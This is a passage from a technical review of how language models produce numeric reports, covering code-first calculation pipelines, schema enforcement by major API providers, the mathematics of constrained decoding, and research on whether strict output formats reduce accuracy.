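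However, the models in the reasoning condition had no access to the data, so they could not have calculated the right estimates. Dotter and Shao used the condition mainly to check whether models had already seen the answers in training. The comparison therefore does not show whether prose or code is better at calculating from the same record.

Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report that models using code answered 75% to 92% of the descriptive questions correctly. ChatGPT 5.1 answered all the causal questions correctly, but not all the questions about population estimates.

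Access to code also does not guarantee that a model will use it. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on building financial models. Both often typed fixed values into cells that should have contained formulas. The results looked complete but would not update when an input changed.

### Calculating before the model writes

A developer can avoid relying on the model's choice by having ordinary code calculate every derived figure in advance. The most detailed test of this design comes from Eight Sleep, a company that sells sleep-tracking mattress covers. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) compared the design with single-call prompting on 280 nights of sleep from 20 people.

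The task was to write a short message about the previous night. Code first compared the night's measurements with the user's own baseline and ranked the results to decide which one to report. It then used the logged evidence to decide which explanations the message could mention, and condensed the results into a brief. A language model turned the brief into prose in one call.

In one example, the brief gave the user's heart rate variability as 34.2 milliseconds against a baseline of 41.3, a fall of 17%. The model wrote that it had "dropped to 34 ms, down 17% from your baseline". Under the rules, the model could copy the possible explanations in the brief, which included alcohol and stress, but could not add others or recalculate the numbers.

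Cheng and colleagues compared the pipeline with two baselines in which a single model call did all the analysis and writing. One baseline received raw data and the rules. The other also received tables of measurements, worked examples and instructions to use only supported numbers. They then tested the pipeline's parts by giving one step at a time to a model and leaving the others in code.

The table gives averages across six models: GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of gpt-oss, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The numeric error rate is the share of numbers in the text that the source data did not support. The last two columns give the share of messages that reported the wrong measurement and the share that gave an unsupported explanation.

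| Design | Numeric error rate | Wrong measurement | Unsupported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code does everything except the final writing | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Single call with raw data and rules | 24.5% | 80.2% | 11.2% |
| Single call with tables and examples added | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |
| Pipeline, but a model makes the comparisons | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
| Pipeline, but a model ranks the measurements | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
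| Pipeline, but a model selects the explanations | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Pipeline, but a model prepares the brief | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the numeric errors came from the comparisons. One message told a user who had slept 5 hours 47 minutes that this was 1 hour 38 minutes below average. The average was 6 hours 56 minutes, so the correct difference was 1 hour 9 minutes.

More surprisingly, letting a model repackage the results into the brief raised the numeric error rate from 0.7% to 4.8%, even though code had already made the comparisons, ranked them and selected the explanations. Errors can evidently enter when a model passes correct results to the writer, so it makes sense to let code prepare the brief as well.

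The two baselines have similar averages, but the added tables and examples affected individual models very differently. GPT-5 nano's numeric error rate fell from 54.2% to 3.4%, while the smaller gpt-oss model's rose from 15.5% to 38.9%. Four of the six models made more numeric errors with the tables and examples than without them. The pipeline's error rates varied much less, at 0.3% to 0.4% for five models and 2.0% for the larger gpt-oss model.

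These results are good evidence for calculating first, but the size of the advantage may not carry over to other reports. Cheng and colleagues were testing their own company's product, and a measurement counted as wrong if it broke the company's selection rule, even if a doctor would have found it more important. None of the six models was a frontier model. One baseline had to do the whole analysis from raw data, and the other had tables but still had to work out what to report and how to describe it. A model writing from a finished statistical record has much less to calculate.

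None of the baselines could run code, so an important comparison is also missing. A single model with a Python interpreter might have avoided many of the miscalculated differences. The scoring could also have exaggerated the gap if it counted correct calculations as unsupported when the stored facts lacked the resulting figure.

The paper's abstract also lists lower cost as an advantage over both baselines, but the full results only partly support this. The pipeline was much cheaper than the baseline with raw data but, for all six models, slightly more expensive than the baseline with tables and examples.

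### Correct arithmetic, wrong calculation

An interpreter runs a wrong formula without warning. If the program for the trial divides by the treatment rate instead of the control rate, it returns 40.1%. If it averages the two groups' rates to get an overall event rate, it returns 17.8%, whereas dividing the 145 events by the 817 patients gives 17.7%. The two results are close only because the groups are nearly the same size.

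Both mistakes have counterparts in tests of AI models. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) describes a model that had to divide a company's operating cash flow of $945 million by its deferred revenue from funeral plans sold in advance. The model used a similarly named figure of $16 billion instead of the correct $1.76 billion, so its answer was about one-ninth of the correct value. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) gives the example of averaging the books' average ratings when the question called for the average of all the individual ratings.

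Such errors are common when models analyse raw data. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In the best of four set-ups, 18 of the 87 programs that ran gave a wrong result without an error message. In the worst, 46 of 71 did, mostly because they had selected the wrong rows. Showing agents diagnostics before they tried again hardly helped. They produced a correct result in 14 of 20 cases, compared with 10 of 15 when they made a fresh attempt without diagnostics.

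*Fail Loudly* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that repeatedly checked its own work. The agent had returned normal-looking output in 405 of 580 runs that scored zero. Crashes cause few of the failures in strong models. Among the GPT-5.5 failures that *CODA-BENCH* (2026) sampled and examined by hand, 44.0% came from wrong analysis logic, 33.0% from not finding the right data, and only 6.5% from crashes and other problems in running the code.

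These agents had to find, filter and combine data, so their error rates are probably much higher than those of a model working from a short, finished record. But the record for the trial still has two fields called `rate_percent` and two differences, so a program can use the wrong field or difference, just as a sentence can.

Code can also contradict the text around it. Ran and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a problem that explicitly required one published set of coefficients for the spread of a smoke plume. The model stated that it had used them, but its code contained a different set, so a reader who checked only the explanation would have missed the error.

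The data may even be about the wrong subject. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, it loaded a sample file about AMD, a rival chipmaker. Python calculated the growth rates correctly, and a checking program confirmed that every number in the answer matched the calculations, but the answer presented AMD's revenue as NVIDIA's.

Code therefore works best when a person has chosen the formula and inputs in advance. For the trial, the analyst could add the relative reduction to the record before any model sees it:

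```json
"relative_reduction_unadjusted": {
  "percent": 28.6,
  "formula": "(control rate - treatment rate) / control rate",
  "inputs": "patient and event counts",
  "rounding": "once, to one decimal place"
}
```

If code calculates the derived figures, a reviewer can check each formula once, and the model only has to copy the results. Clear labels also matter because Nigenda and colleagues found that poorly labelled variables made every model they tested less accurate.

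Even with the figure stored, a model can still calculate others. It might divide the age-adjusted difference of 3.1 points by the control rate of 20.7% and report an adjusted reduction of 15%. That figure is unsupported because the record does not give age-adjusted rates for the two groups. Keeping it out of the report requires either a claim ledger, which lists the permitted claims before writing begins, or a check afterwards that traces every calculated figure to an approved formula.

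## How strict formats are enforced, and what they guarantee

A checked figure in the record can still end up in the wrong place in the report. A strict format may help, because it can give every figure its own labelled field. For the trial, a developer might ask for a JSON object with one field for each event rate and another for the conclusion. How reliably the model follows that format depends on how the developer enforces it.

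### Three levels of enforcement

The simplest method is to describe the format in the prompt, often by pasting in the schema, and rely on the model to follow it. Older models often failed. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that an early version of GPT-4 matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time in OpenAI's tests. A version of GPT-4o trained on complicated schemas reached 93%.

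The next level is validation with retries. A program checks the finished output against the schema and asks the model again if the check fails. If each attempt independently has a 93% chance of passing, three attempts in a row would all fail about three times in 10,000. The real figure is probably higher, since a model that fails a schema once is likely to fail it again. A well-formed report with a wrong figure passes the check, so it never triggers a retry.

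Constrained decoding, which acts while the model is still writing, raised GPT-4o's score in the same tests from 93% to 100%. Validation still has the advantage that a validator can be any program, so it can test rules that a schema can't express, such as whether the reported difference equals the control rate minus the treatment rate.

### From schema to permitted tokens

A minimal schema for the trial report looks like this:

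```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "treatment_rate": {"type": "number"},
    "control_rate": {"type": "number"},
    "conclusion": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["treatment_rate", "control_rate", "conclusion"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` line makes all three fields compulsory, and the line after it forbids any others.

Software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which character sequences are valid. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can describe objects nested to any depth. Some other tools use finite-state machines, which work well for simple schemas but can fail to match brackets in deeply nested ones.

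Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows. At the start, the grammar allows an opening brace but not a digit. After `"treatment_rate":`, it allows a digit but not a quotation mark, which would begin a text value.

The software then masks the invalid tokens, which means setting their probabilities to zero, and renormalises the rest so that they add up to one again. In a simplified form of the notation in Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, the new probability of a token s is

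P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if s is in V, and 0 otherwise, where Z = Σ P(s′) over all s′ in V

Here P is the model's original probability for a token, given everything before it, V is the set of permitted tokens, and Z is the total probability P assigns to the tokens in V.

Suppose the model has just written `"treatment_rate":` and gives "14" a probability of 0.90. It gives 0.05 to "20", the start of the control rate, and 0.05 to a quotation mark. The mask removes the quotation mark, so Z is 0.95. The probability of "14" rises to 0.947 and that of "20" to 0.053, so the correct figure is still 18 times as likely as the wrong one. Masking can't make 14.8 more likely relative to 20.7, because both are valid numbers.

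### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google enforce

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a mode that constrains a model's output to a developer's schema. Each supports a different subset of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. The table follows their documentation from August to October 2026 (OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs*).

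| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for a number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multiples, such as steps of 0.1 | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Patterns that text must match | Yes | Simple ones | Not listed |
| List of permitted values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Null as a permitted value | Yes | Yes, within a limit | Yes |
| Fields the model may leave out | No | Yes, up to 24 | Yes |

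OpenAI does not support numeric limits or text patterns for fine-tuned models (models that a customer has trained further on its own examples). A company that fine-tunes a model on its past reports therefore could not use those limits or patterns with it.

If a developer sends Anthropic a schema with a minimum or maximum, the request fails with an error. Most of the company's programming libraries avoid this by moving the limit from the schema into the field's description. Some of them then check the finished answer against the original limit, but one of the TypeScript helpers does not. With that helper, a limit that appears to be enforced by the schema is only an instruction to the model.

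The guarantee also has exceptions. A model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal need not match the schema. OpenAI reports refusals in a separate field. Anthropic marks them with a stop reason but returns the same status code as for a success, so a program that checks only the status code will miss them. Output can also break off in the middle of the object if it reaches the length limit, which is most likely with long tables. Google lists neither problem among its limitations, but checking for both is sensible with its models too.

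Anthropic's models may also change the capitalisation of a value from a permitted list. More importantly for reports, developers can't combine Anthropic's JSON mode with its citations feature, which links statements to passages in the source documents.

None of the companies promises correct values. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes guaranteed adherence to a schema, but Google tells developers in its documentation to validate the values and prepare for output that matches the schema and is still wrong.

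### A valid report with the groups swapped

The following output satisfies every rule in the trial schema:

```json
{
  "treatment_rate": 20.7,
  "control_rate": 14.8,
  "conclusion": "The event rate was 5.9 percentage points higher with treatment."
}
```

The figures are real, the subtraction is correct and the conclusion agrees with both rates. Only a comparison with the source record would show that the model had swapped the groups. Tighter rules for `treatment_rate` block some errors, but most such rules would still allow this one.

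| Rule for `treatment_rate` | Examples it blocks | Examples it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 100 | 148, −14.8 | 0.148, 41.8, 20.7 |
| Exactly one decimal place | 0.148, 14.81 | 41.8, 20.7 |
| Either of the two event rates in the record | 41.8 | 20.7 |
| Exactly 14.8 | Every other number | A false statement in `conclusion` |

The range is useful because it catches gross errors, but it does not catch a proportion reported in place of a percentage. A range of 10 to 30 would catch that mistake, though it might exclude the correct rate in the next trial.

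Requiring a number to be a multiple of 0.1 does not guarantee one decimal place, because 15 also passes. The rule can also reject correct figures, because computers store most decimals only approximately. Python calculates 20.7 divided by 0.1 as 206.99999999999997, so a validator that divides and checks for a whole number would reject the control rate of 20.7, though it would accept the treatment rate. A safer choice is to store the rate as text and require one or two digits, a point and one more digit. Constrained decoding can enforce that pattern in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

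A list of permitted values taken from the source record is a much stronger constraint, because it rules out altered digits and invented numbers in that field. Shorter lists work better because they leave fewer wrong values to choose from. If a field could hold any of the 13 numbers in the trial record, the model could still report 61, the number of events, as a percentage.

Lists can also exclude correct answers. If a field requires the relative reduction and the list contains only those 13 numbers, the model can't write the correct answer, 28.6, and has to choose one of the 13. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make the correct answer less likely, given the same prompt and reasoning, but their proof applies only if the constraint permits that answer. A developer who uses a list therefore has to calculate the derived figures first and include them in it.

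When the list contains only one value, there is nothing to select, so ordinary software could insert the figure through a placeholder instead of having the model write it.

All of these rules apply to one field, while most of a report is prose. The schema above lets `conclusion` contain any sentence and any number. A developer could forbid digits there with a text pattern, but "nearly doubled", "one in seven", and "higher" where the record supports "lower" would still pass. A separate field for the direction of the effect, limited to "lower", "higher" and "no clear difference", would give software a definite value to check, although the model could still choose the wrong one.

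Schemas help most with omissions. If the schema requires fields for the age-adjusted difference and both ends of its interval, a complete output can't leave them out. The values may be wrong, but a reviewer will know where to find them.

### Required fields with no data

The same rule can produce a made-up number when the record has no value for the field. Suppose a company's template requires `median_follow_up_months` as a number, but the trial record contains no follow-up time. Without a constraint, the model might give "not recorded" a probability of 0.97 and spread the other 0.03 over various numbers. The grammar permits only numbers, so the mask removes "not recorded" and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one. The model then has to output a number, such as a plausible 18 months.

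One of Anthropic's own examples has this flaw. Its invoice schema requires a customer name, but the sample invoice gives only an invoice number, a date and a total. A model can at least return an empty string in a text field, but a number field has no equivalent, and a reader would mistake a 0 for an actual result.

OpenAI warns that its models always try to fit the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input has nothing to do with it. The company suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases, but this works only if the schema permits them. For numbers, the usual way is to allow null, the JSON marker for a missing value:

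```json
"median_follow_up_months": {
  "type": ["number", "null"],
  "description": "Null if the source record has no follow-up time."
}
```

The model can now use null as a valid way to report a missing figure. It may still invent a number or write null for a figure that the record contains, so software should check the nulls against the record. The documentation gives no data on how much allowing null reduces invented numbers.

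If a field that allows null also has a list of permitted values, the list must include null, because JSON Schema requires a value to satisfy both the type and the list. OpenAI's example of an optional field makes the mistake of allowing null as a type but listing only "F" and "C" as values.

Large templates can also exceed Anthropic's limit of 16 fields per request that accept more than one type, including fields that accept null. For schemas that are too complex, Anthropic recommends making optional fields required where possible and having the model supply a default. That is reasonable for settings with a sensible default, but a missing statistic has none. It would be safer to generate the schema from the record and include a field only when there is data for it.

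### How often valid output contains wrong values

Two benchmarks measure the gap between how often models get the structure right and how often they get the content right. In the larger one, *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each answer with a reference answer. Schema validity is the share of outputs that satisfy the schema. Value accuracy is the share of fields in the reference answer that the model filled with exactly the right value. An output that fails the schema gets a value accuracy of zero.

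The sources were passages from Wikipedia, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. The researchers converted the scans to text beforehand, so the models did not have to read images. The table shows the best value accuracy of any model next to the results for GPT-5.4, which had the highest schema validity overall.

| Source | Records | GPT-5.4, schema validity | GPT-5.4, value accuracy | Best value accuracy |
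|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) |
| Scanned documents | 209 | 92.0% | 54.6% | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 86.9% | 18.0% | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Overall | 5,324 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 80.4% (GLM-4.7) |

The overall scores mostly reflect the Wikipedia passages, which carry about 93% of the weight. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5.4's outputs failed the schema, so nearly all of its lost accuracy came from outputs that a validator would have accepted. In one meeting transcript, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35".

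The benchmark's error rate of one in five can't be assumed to apply to the figures in a structured report, because the benchmark tests extraction from text, whereas a source record already has its values in labelled fields. The scoring is also very strict. A model that writes "United States" where the reference has "American" gets no credit, and a list with the right items in a different order loses credit for every item that has moved. If a model leaves out the first item of a list, all the later ones count as wrong too, which probably explains part of the sharp drop in scores on transcripts.

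Some schemas include free text. One example asks whether two film directors have the same nationality and requires two names, two nationalities, a true-or-false answer and a sentence of reasoning. A model that got every fact right but worded the reasoning differently would score five out of six, or 83%. GLM-4.7 matched the whole reference answer for about half of the Wikipedia questions, so not every record can have such a field. On a measure that gives credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9% overall.

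Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. They estimate that about 3% of the reference answers for the Wikipedia passages contained errors before correction. They work for JigsawStack, a company whose extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, is among the 21 models.

For the main results, the researchers only put the schema in the prompt, which is the weakest level of enforcement. They tested real enforcement on three models, using the meeting transcripts. Value accuracy hardly changed (−0.7 to +3.3 percentage points). Schema validity rose by almost 10 points for both Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, which should not happen if the guarantee holds. The researchers do not explain the drop, but truncation is one possibility because they limited outputs to 2,048 tokens.

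The other benchmark, *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), compares levels of enforcement directly. It tests how well 22 open models extract data from 995 messages, such as support tickets and sick-leave requests. Every message contained all the information its schema required. The table gives totals across all 22 models.

| Result | Schema in the prompt only | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
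|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
| Outputs that were entirely correct | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement almost eliminated complete failures but did not produce more correct outputs. Some of the increase in wrong values is expected, because an output that fails completely has no values to count. This does not explain the larger models' results, however. DeepSeek-R1 14B had one complete failure and 433 entirely correct outputs without enforcement, compared with no failures and 364 entirely correct outputs with it. For GPT-4o, which the researchers ran for comparison, outputs with errors rose from 473 to 555. Many of these errors may be small differences in wording, since any departure from the reference text counted as a wrong value. Even so, the pattern differs from the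 small test by Singh and colleagues, and researchers disagree about whether enforcement itself makes the content worse.

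## Whether strict formats make the content less accurate

Language models often give better answers if they write out intermediate steps first, because every token they write becomes input for the next one. A model that has written "84 / 405 = 20.7%" can use that figure later in its answer. A strict format can leave no room for such steps. Since 2024, researchers have disputed whether strict formats make answers worse and, if so, whether the cause is constrained decoding, the request for a format, or the missing intermediate steps.

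### The first experiment and a rebuttal

The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with several ways of getting structured output. These included asking for JSON in the prompt and using JSON mode, an API setting that makes the output valid JSON. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school-level word problems and on a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names.

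| Model | Task | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Word problems | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| | Last letters | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Word problems | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| | Last letters | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Word problems | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| | Last letters | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

The collapse on the letter puzzle came, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, the model put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in every response, so it answered before it did any reasoning.

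Strict formats did not lower accuracy on every task. When Gemini had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 84.9%. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a fully enforced schema, and most of the loss disappeared. The model scored 91.7% on the word problems with the schema, compared with 94.6% in free text, and did slightly better on the letter puzzle with the schema.

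Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) on behalf of dottxt, the company that makes the constrained decoding library Outlines. Kurt's main objection was that the prompts were not comparable. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not mention JSON, describe the tool or list the fields.

Kurt reran the tests on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that showed the required structure and a worked example. The model scored 78% on the word problems and 77% on the letter puzzle with the structure enforced, and 77% and 73% without enforcement. The puzzle had only 150 questions, so the four-point difference is six answers. The rerun is good evidence that a clear prompt prevents the collapse, but weak evidence for Kurt's further claim that structure improves performance. Kurt's company sells structured generation, so it had a stake in the result.

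### Small models and delayed constraints

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main experiment, three models, ranging from 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each attempted 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. Enforcing a schema with room for only the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

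A smaller experiment with four models compared more designs:

| Design | Correct answers | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 31.5% | 70.0% |
| Enforced schema with only an answer | 26.8% | 99.0% |
| Enforced schema with reasoning and an answer | 36.5% | 97.8% |
| Free reasoning first, format afterwards | 40.7% | 100.0% |

Delaying the constraint until the model had solved the problem raised accuracy by 13.9 points over the answer-only schema, with no loss of validity. A reasoning field inside the schema recovered most of that difference. The test used only 20 problems of each type, and Ray presents the results as guidance for design, not as firm estimates. SmolLM2 1.7B was an exception in the main experiment, where the answer-only schema made it more accurate because its unconstrained JSON was so poor.

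Ray's calendar experiment is more worrying for reports, because it mostly required copying. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries with fields such as date, attendee and duration. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 91.5% of the entries were correct. When software enforced the schema, only 48.0% were, though every output was valid in both conditions. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only mistake was the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A mathematical result makes it doubtful that constrained decoding corrupted these numbers, even though the experiment looks like strong evidence that it did.

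### Why masking alone cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the reported losses to differences in prompts and output formats. Their argument starts with a proof about masking, the step that removes forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose the correct answer consists of T tokens. Let x be the prompt and R the reasoning that the model has already written. Without a constraint, the probability of the correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

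P(correct | x, R) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here pₜ is the probability of the correct token at step t, given the prompt, the reasoning and the correct tokens before it. Masking divides each pₜ by Zₜ, the total probability of the permitted tokens at that step. The new probability is therefore

P_C(correct | x, R) = P(correct | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most one, so dividing by their product never lowers the probability. It raises the probability if the mask removes a token that the model might otherwise have chosen at any step.

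The proof has two conditions. The first, that the constraint must permit the correct answer, is easy to satisfy with a sensible schema.

Most of the dispute is about the second condition, that R must be the same with and without the constraint. Suppose a model calculates the trial's relative reduction correctly 95% of the time when it writes out the working, but only 60% of the time when it starts with the answer. A schema with a single number field leaves no room for the working. Masking might raise the 60% slightly, as the proof predicts, but accuracy would still be far below 95%. Tam and colleagues' JSON mode and Ray's answer-only schema both changed the reasoning in this way, so their losses do not contradict the proof.

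A reasoning field does not fully meet the condition either. If software enforces JSON from the first character, the constraint also affects how the model reasons. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect is then indeterminate, because the constraint may exclude good reasoning as well as bad.

Their experiments fit this account. The table shows accuracy on the letter puzzle for four of the eleven open models. The models reasoned either inside the JSON or in free text before it.

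| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, not enforced | Reasoning inside JSON, enforced | Reasoning before JSON, not enforced | Reasoning before JSON, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0% | 9.8% | 54.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

Enforcement raised accuracy for every model in the table, but the two weakest gained much more from moving the reasoning out of the JSON. For Qwen3 8B, reasoning inside the JSON worked slightly better.

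Enforcement sometimes raised scores by making the output parseable rather than by improving the answer. On the word problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without enforcement and 86.7% with it, mainly because almost none of its unenforced output parsed. The scoring rejected even correct JSON if the model wrapped it in Markdown code fences.

In the letter puzzle, the enforced format also required exactly four letters. That rule accounts for Llama's whole gain from 53.6% to 71.0%, since enforcing the JSON alone added nothing. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the rule made it supply the missing letter. Restricting a report field to a list of permitted values can help in the same way.

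The proof also casts doubt on whether masking caused the calendar errors. All 200 unenforced entries were already valid, so a mask that accepted the same outputs would have had almost nothing to remove, and accuracy should have stayed near 91.5%. The decoder may have accepted fewer outputs than the validator did, since constrained decoders often fix the order of the fields and the spacing between them. Ray does not identify the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which program did the constrained decoding. A developer should therefore compare enforced and unenforced output on the software that will produce the reports.

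### How masking can still favour the wrong number

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that masking distorts a model's probabilities. A small example shows that this result and the proof are both correct, although they seem to conflict.

Suppose a model is about to write a two-part figure. The first digit is equally likely to be "4", which is correct, or "5". After each digit, the format permits only one continuation. The model gives that continuation a probability of 0.9 after "4" but 0.1 after "5". The remaining probability goes to continuations the format forbids.

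| Method | Correct output | Valid but wrong output | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Masking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Discard invalid outputs and draw again | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the correct output has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Masking leaves the first digit at 50:50 because both digits can lead to a valid output. It then forces the only permitted continuation of whichever digit came first, so the correct output has a probability of 0.50. If software instead discards every invalid output and prompts the model again, the probability of the correct output rises to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, because valid outputs have a total probability of 0.50 without a constraint.

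Nguyen and colleagues find that masking helps when they compare 0.50 with 0.45, whereas Park and colleagues find a distortion when they compare 0.50 with 0.90. The model gave a low probability to continuing after "5", which was useful evidence against that digit, but masking does not use that evidence.

To keep that evidence, the software would have to multiply the probability of each token by the chance that the unconstrained model would then produce a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the example, the weights would be 0.5 × 0.9 for "4" and 0.5 × 0.1 for "5", which gives the correct ratio of nine to one. Calculating the chance exactly is impractical for a real model because it has too many possible continuations.

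In the example, masking raises the probability of a correct output by only 0.05 but makes a valid, wrong output ten times as likely. Accuracy reflects only the first change. This is often a bad trade for a report, because software can catch an invalid output but a plausible wrong figure may reach the reader.

Park and colleagues found a large distortion in a real model, Mixtral 8x7B. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. When they enforced a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The proof does not rule this out, because it concerns tasks with a single correct answer. This task had many, and the grammar excluded most of them. The same could happen with a report's conclusion, which a model can word correctly in many ways.

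*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar to show the size of the bias. If all 17 permitted strings are equally probable, 00000 should appear in one of every 17 outputs, but with masking it appears in half.

Discarding invalid outputs and redrawing avoids the distortion but can be slow. The example needs two draws on average, and a format that the model satisfies only 1% of the time needs 100. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a faster version that learns from rejected outputs and still preserves the model's relative probabilities. Ordinary validation with retries also preserves them, provided the model samples at random and starts afresh with the same prompt each time.

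### How much of the loss comes from the decoder

In practice, the distortion may be a small part of the problem. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had also worked on the distortion paper, so they had no obvious reason to understate the distortion.

One study tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those 39, the effect was already present when the prompt asked for the format but nothing enforced it. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

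One reason may be that models write less when they have to use a format. In 71% of the comparisons, the structured answer was shorter than the free one. Models were most likely to stop answering correctly when the format made their output much shorter or much longer.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by at most 5.7 points. Enforcing it through the decoder lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

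Newer commercial models usually do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average in Lee and colleagues' tests, with or without enforcement. GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points under enforced XML. It sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder about how to solve the problem instead of a solution.

These models can still lose accuracy when the template is demanding. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Hengxin Fan (2026) asked for a long JSON object that included the known values, the approach and a check of every step. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers hit the length limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.6 points. GPT-4o mini lost 28.0 points even with enough space to finish, so length limits cannot explain every loss.

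Fan also required GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, which is how models pass values to other software. Its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free text, because it usually sent the answer without writing any reasoning.

Fan argues that formats do the most harm when a task is already near the limit of a model's ability. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, still fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, though the difference was only seven answers out of 133.

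### Reason first, format last

Reasoning before formatting recovered much of the loss in several of these experiments. In Fan's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 82.0% when it solved the problem in free text and then wrote the JSON, compared with 54.3% when it did both at once. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely in one call and reformat the answer in another, which significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two. Letting models reason privately before giving a structured answer improved 43 but worsened 11.

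Nearly all of this evidence comes from puzzles and mathematics problems with short answers. None of the experiments measured the accuracy of numbers in a long report. Writing a report from finished statistical output takes less reasoning than solving such problems, so a strict format should reduce accuracy less.

Tests on simpler tasks support this expectation. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt. With one of the two decoding programs, enforcing the schema raised the content score of Llama 3.2 1B from 77.1% to 98.6% and did not lower any model's score. Part of the gain was in format rather than accuracy, because without enforcement some models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number.

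Enforcing the schema did not correct misunderstandings. When a task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search, which was valid under the schema.

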